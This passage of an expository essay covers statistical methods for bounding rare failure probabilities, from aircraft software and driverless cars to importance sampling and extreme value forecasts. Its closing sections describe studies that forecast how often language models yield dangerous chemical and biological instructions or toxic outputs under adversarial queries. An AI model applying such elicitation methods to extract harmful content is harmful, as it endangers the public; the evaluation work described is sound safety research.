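| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 35 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 347 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 9.5 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 95 years |

An engineer who needs a lower limit than the test time allows has to put an assumption in place of the missing data.

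### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Software that controls aircraft or reactors has traditionally had to meet a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test this. A system that just meets 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take three times as long, with no failures during the test.

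Systems that receive few inputs are an exception, because testers can run through the inputs faster than they arrive in service. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. But a digital flight controller handles ten or more inputs per second, and testers can't speed that up much.

Butler and Finelli also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failure rates observed as programmers find and fix bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

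Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that developers usually don't rigorously demonstrate that they have met them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Even a record without failures gives little assurance about future operation. With the uniform prior, a system that has worked for $n$ steps has a probability of $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, or about 50%, of working for another $n$.

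### The mileage of driverless cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The death rate for human driving in the US was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

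Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now almost covered that distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo car, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and adds that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The Dallas crash happened in August 2026, after the mileage count ended.

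If Waymo's cars were in only two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. Counting only crashes that Waymo caused would leave none and lower the limit to 1.1. Comparing that limit with the human rate would favour Waymo, because the human rate includes deaths regardless of who caused them and covers all American roads. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* points out that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to treat fatal crashes as a separate category in its statistics.

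The same miles are enough to assess more frequent events. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. This is strong evidence about serious crashes in general, although Waymo chose the human benchmark itself. It is weaker evidence about deaths alone.

The software also changed while the test miles were being driven. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software. Under that rule, every update resets the mileage count to zero.

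### Adding prior knowledge

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* considers a new contrast agent for X-ray images. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had such a reaction. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. Winkler and his co-authors instead chose a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the risk of the old agent, and a 95% probability that the risk was below 0.75%. With this prior, the 95% limit after the 167 patients was 0.11%, one sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit.

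Most of this gain comes from a belief the analyst never stated. Many distributions fit the two judgments, and the beta distribution the analyst used gives a 66% probability that the new agent's risk is below one in a million, compared with the old agent's risk of 1,500 in a million. Another beta prior with the same mean puts much less weight near zero and gives a limit of 0.36%, even though it assigns a higher probability to the risk being below 0.75%.

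Winkler, Smith and their co-authors became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. With that rate, and a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, the probability that she was ill is 1.7% (they print 1.8%). Their own estimate of the false-positive rate, based on what experts knew about the test, gives 5.3%. Using the upper limit as the estimate therefore made her illness look less likely. In a verified model, using an upper limit as the estimate for a protective transition, such as an automatic shutdown, can likewise make the system look safer than it is.

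Conservative Bayesian inference avoids assuming beliefs that the expert has not stated. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the expert states only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". The analyst then uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those consistent with this belief.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies claims of this kind, in which an expert is confident but not certain. Suppose the pump's engineer is 99% sure that $p$ is at most 0.00001 and says nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, all of that 1% falls on $p = 1$, so the probability of a rupture at the next step is about 1%. A log of 1,000 clean steps rules out such high values, and because the prior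 already makes low values believable, the worst case falls to 0.0014%.

For a confidence limit, let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $b$ be the larger value that the engineer wants to claim as a limit. The worst prior puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, where a clean log is least likely among the permitted low values. It puts the rest just above $b$, where a clean log is most likely among the values that would make the claim false. After $n$ clean steps, the confidence that $p \le b$ is then

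$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

The table shows how many clean steps bring this to 95% for $b = 0.0001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$. Without a prior, the engineer needs 29,956.

| Prior confidence that $p \le 0.00001$ | Clean steps needed to claim $p \le 0.0001$ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 94% | 2,100 |
| 95% | 0 |

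Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proposed a variant of the method for driverless cars because earlier analyses had ignored what engineers know before road testing begins. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that this variant could make the required mileage feasible for developers who already have relatively high confidence.

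In the table, however, the saving is large only when the engineer already believes almost everything the test is supposed to show. With 80% prior confidence that $p$ is below 10⁻¹⁰, claiming a limit of 10⁻⁹ still takes 1.7 billion clean steps instead of 3 billion. The guarantee is conditional. It holds for every prior that fits the stated belief, but the engineer can't use a clean log of feasible length to check whether that belief was justified.

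*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the engineer isn't sure the tests are independent, a long enough series without failures lowers confidence in the upper limit on $p$. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that $p$ is 0.00001 and otherwise thinks it is just above 0.0001, with a 1% suspicion that the test steps are all copies of a single step. Confidence in the lower value rises to 99.7% after 50,000 clean steps, then falls to 94% after 500,000 and 90% after a million. By then even a good pump would probably have ruptured if the steps had been independent, so the best explanation of the clean log is that the steps were copies. In some conditions an occasional isolated failure raises the confidence that can be reached, because it is evidence against copying.

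### Multiplying the rates of separate faults

If a disaster requires several faults at once, an engineer can measure the probability of each fault separately and multiply the probabilities. As an earlier section showed, if two independent safeguards have each passed 1,000 tests, the upper limit on the probability that both fail is 2.2 in a million. Testing the pair directly would take about 1.3 million trials to reach the same limit.

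Butler and Finelli apply this to three versions of a program, written by separate teams, which vote on every output. The system fails only if at least two versions are wrong about the same input. If each version fails with probability $v$ and the failures are independent, the probability of this is

$$3v^2-2v^3.$$

With $v = 10^{-6}$ and one input per second, the system fails within an hour with probability of about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, they say, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to about 1%. (The upper end is really about 0.5%, because every system failure uses up at least two version failures.)

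When two safeguards share a cause of failure, multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often they fail together, and by a larger factor the more reliable they are. Suppose each safeguard fails once in 100 demands, and 5% of those failures come from a power cut that disables both. They fail together in 0.059% of demands, about six times the product of their rates. If each fails only once in 10,000 demands, with the same 5% share, they fail together about 500 times as often as the product of their rates.

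Engineers can make it plausible that physical faults are independent by giving each part its own housing and power supply. But separate teams can make the same programming errors, because these errors come from human reasoning, which the teams share. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicts, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

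Testing can't confirm that versions fail independently at the low failure rates that matter, because joint failures are too rare to show up in a feasible test. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would put the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion hours, over 300 times too low. Multiplying component failure rates is therefore valid only if the components fail independently, an assumption that rests on engineering argument.

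The probability that faults A and B both occur is $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$, whether or not the faults are independent. $P(B\mid A)$ is the probability that B occurs in the circumstances in which A has occurred, and it may be large enough to measure in a few hundred tests. To run those tests, the engineer has to be able to create those circumstances, including whatever caused A.

### Making rare events frequent in simulation

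The circumstances that lead to a rare event are easy to create in a simulation. Importance sampling, which dates from the 1950s, simulates a changed model in which the event is common, then corrects for the change. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) describes it as ordinary simulation of a biased Markov chain, with a correction factor called the likelihood.

Suppose the pump's model gives rupture a probability of $p = 10^{-9}$ per step, and the engineer wants the probability of a rupture within 100 steps. The answer is about 10⁻⁷, so plain simulation would produce one rupture in ten million runs. The engineer instead simulates a pump that ruptures with probability $q = 0.01$ per step, which makes 63% of the runs end in rupture. A run that ruptures at step $k$ counts as

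$$w_k=\frac{p(1-p)^{k-1}}{q(1-q)^{k-1}}$$

instead of 1, and a run without a rupture counts as 0. The biased pump ruptures at step $k$ with probability $q(1-q)^{k-1}$. Multiplying this by $w_k$ gives $p(1-p)^{k-1}$, the probability in the original model, so the average over many runs is correct. With 10,000 runs, the typical error is 0.8% of the answer. Plain simulation would need about 140 billion runs to match it.

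The numerator of the weight comes from the learned model. If the model gives rupture a probability of 0, every run that ruptures gets a weight of 0, and the estimate is 0 however often the biased pump ruptures. In most applications the problem appears even earlier. The algorithm in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) improves the biased chain step by step, but the initial chain must already produce at least a few runs with the rare event. Importance sampling can make estimates of what the model implies more precise, but it can't find a transition that the model lacks.

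Even with a complete model, an estimate can be correct on average but too low in nearly every simulation. Suppose the pump can fail by rupture or by fire, and the engineer makes only ruptures more frequent. Nearly every run will then contain no fires and underestimate the probability of failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) lists "zero collapse", in which an estimator returns 0 for an event that can happen, as one way such methods fail.

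Standard importance sampling also needs exact transition probabilities. Jegourel, Wang and Sun adapted it in 2018 to interval Markov chains, whose probabilities are ranges. For the pump, one set of simulated runs covers the whole range, because changing $p$ changes only the numerators of the weights. The engineer can recompute the weights for each $p$ and take the highest result. If the range runs from 0 to the zero-count bound, the result accounts for the unseen rupture, but its upper end is no lower than the upper limit already set by the log.

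Splitting reaches the rare event in stages without changing the model's probabilities. An importance function assigns each state a number that is higher for states more likely to lead to the event. Whenever a simulated run reaches a higher level, the program copies it and continues each copy separately. If a run gets from each of five levels to the next with probability 0.1, the event has probability 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 runs per stage, or 5,000 in all, the typical error is about 21% if the stages behave independently. Plain simulation would need 2.2 million runs for the same error. Choosing the importance function is difficult. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) derives it automatically for models in which the event also depends on how long timers have been running.

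Splitting does not help with the pump example, because the pump goes from "running" to ruptured in one step. A more detailed model could include the growth of a crack, but the engineer would need data on cracks to build it. Both techniques give a statistical guarantee about the model, which extends to the real pump only if the model's probabilities are valid bounds on the pump's actual probabilities.

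### Sampling rarely visited states on purpose

Engineers can apply the same idea to the real system by starting it in states that it seldom reaches on its own. In the earlier example, the pump switches to backup power about once in 2,000 steps. If it stays on backup power for one step each time, collecting 1,000 samples would take about 2 million steps. If the engineer disconnects the mains instead, it takes 1,000 steps.

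Suppose an ordinary log of 20,000 steps contains ten switches, and engineers also deliberately run the pump on backup power for 1,000 steps without a rupture. With half of δ assigned to each limit, the probability of a switch is at most 0.092% per step, and the probability of a rupture is at most 0.37% per step on backup power. Multiplying the two limits gives at most 3.4 ruptures on backup power per million steps of normal operation. An engineer who only watched the pump in normal operation would need about 885,000 steps without a rupture to show the same limit.

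The result is a guarantee with an ordinary error probability, provided the model's states are right. A pump that an engineer switches over by hand must behave like one that lost its mains supply. If real power failures come with a voltage surge, the test has sampled a different state. The method also reduces uncertainty only about failures that pass through the rare state, so ruptures on mains power remain as uncertain as before.

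Language models suit this approach because testers can restart them from any point in a text. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but periodically shift samples toward unfinished outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare failure. They judge that likelihood from the model's internal activity, so they don't need to train a second model to guide the search. In safety-related tests on small and large models, their estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from plain sampling.

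Here the simulated model is the system itself, so no possible output is missing. But the answer applies only to the prompts the testers supply. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) also point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that provoking severe failures can itself be dangerous.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A log without failures may still show how close the system came to failing. Suppose the engineer records the peak pressure in the pump's casing at each of 1,000 steps, none of which has a rupture. One step in 10 exceeds 50 bar, one in 100 exceeds 60, and one in 1,000 exceeds 70. If this pattern continues, one in 10,000 exceeds 80, so a casing that bursts at 80 bar has a rupture probability of 0.0001 per step.

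Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, gives conditions under which such patterns continue. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict failures of language models that answer far more queries after release than developers can test. For each test query they measured the elicitation probability $p_x$, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a small positive $p_x$ even if the model refuses it every time in an ordinary test. They converted the probabilities to scores,

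$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p_x),$$

and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores,

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives a forecast of the highest score among $n$ queries, $-(\ln n+b)/a$. (The published formula has a minus sign before $b$, which is a slip.)

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested four Claude models on queries that another model wrote to try to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

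The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts for 90,000 queries made from 900 queries did better, with 86% within a factor of ten.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific text, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test that repeatedly sampled whole answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether some query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues list other limits. With only ten scores, the line depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test set. The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt. The later set was at most a thousand times as large as the test set, while actual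 use can involve billions of queries.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk from unseen queries. If $F(\tau)$ is the probability that a query's risk is at most $\tau$, the highest risk among $n$ independent queries exceeds $\tau$ with probability $1-F(\tau)^n$. The 7,725 test texts are 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, so they are far from independent, and a successful forecast on them is weaker evidence than one on 7,725 independent queries.

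Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of prompts for that model gave larger underestimates.

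They explain how this can happen. The method assumes that the straight line continues and that the test set includes the kinds of input with the highest scores. Chance variation in the test scores tends to make the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low, but a rare kind of input missing from the test set makes it too low. For the pump, the pressures recorded on ordinary days form a perfectly straight line but contain no sign that water could freeze at the inlet. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecaster can do better from the same data.

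Extrapolation therefore gives a forecast without an error probability, and it tends to underestimate the risk of unfamiliar kinds of failure. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They train it so that a line through its highest scores on a small set of inputs predicts its highest scores on a large one. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, with training meant to change the model as little as possible, the typical factor was 3.3.

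Similarly, pressure-vessel engineers design a casing to leak before it breaks, so that a dangerous crack becomes visible early. Training of this kind still needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare kinds, just as the engineers need to know that cracks will destroy the casing.
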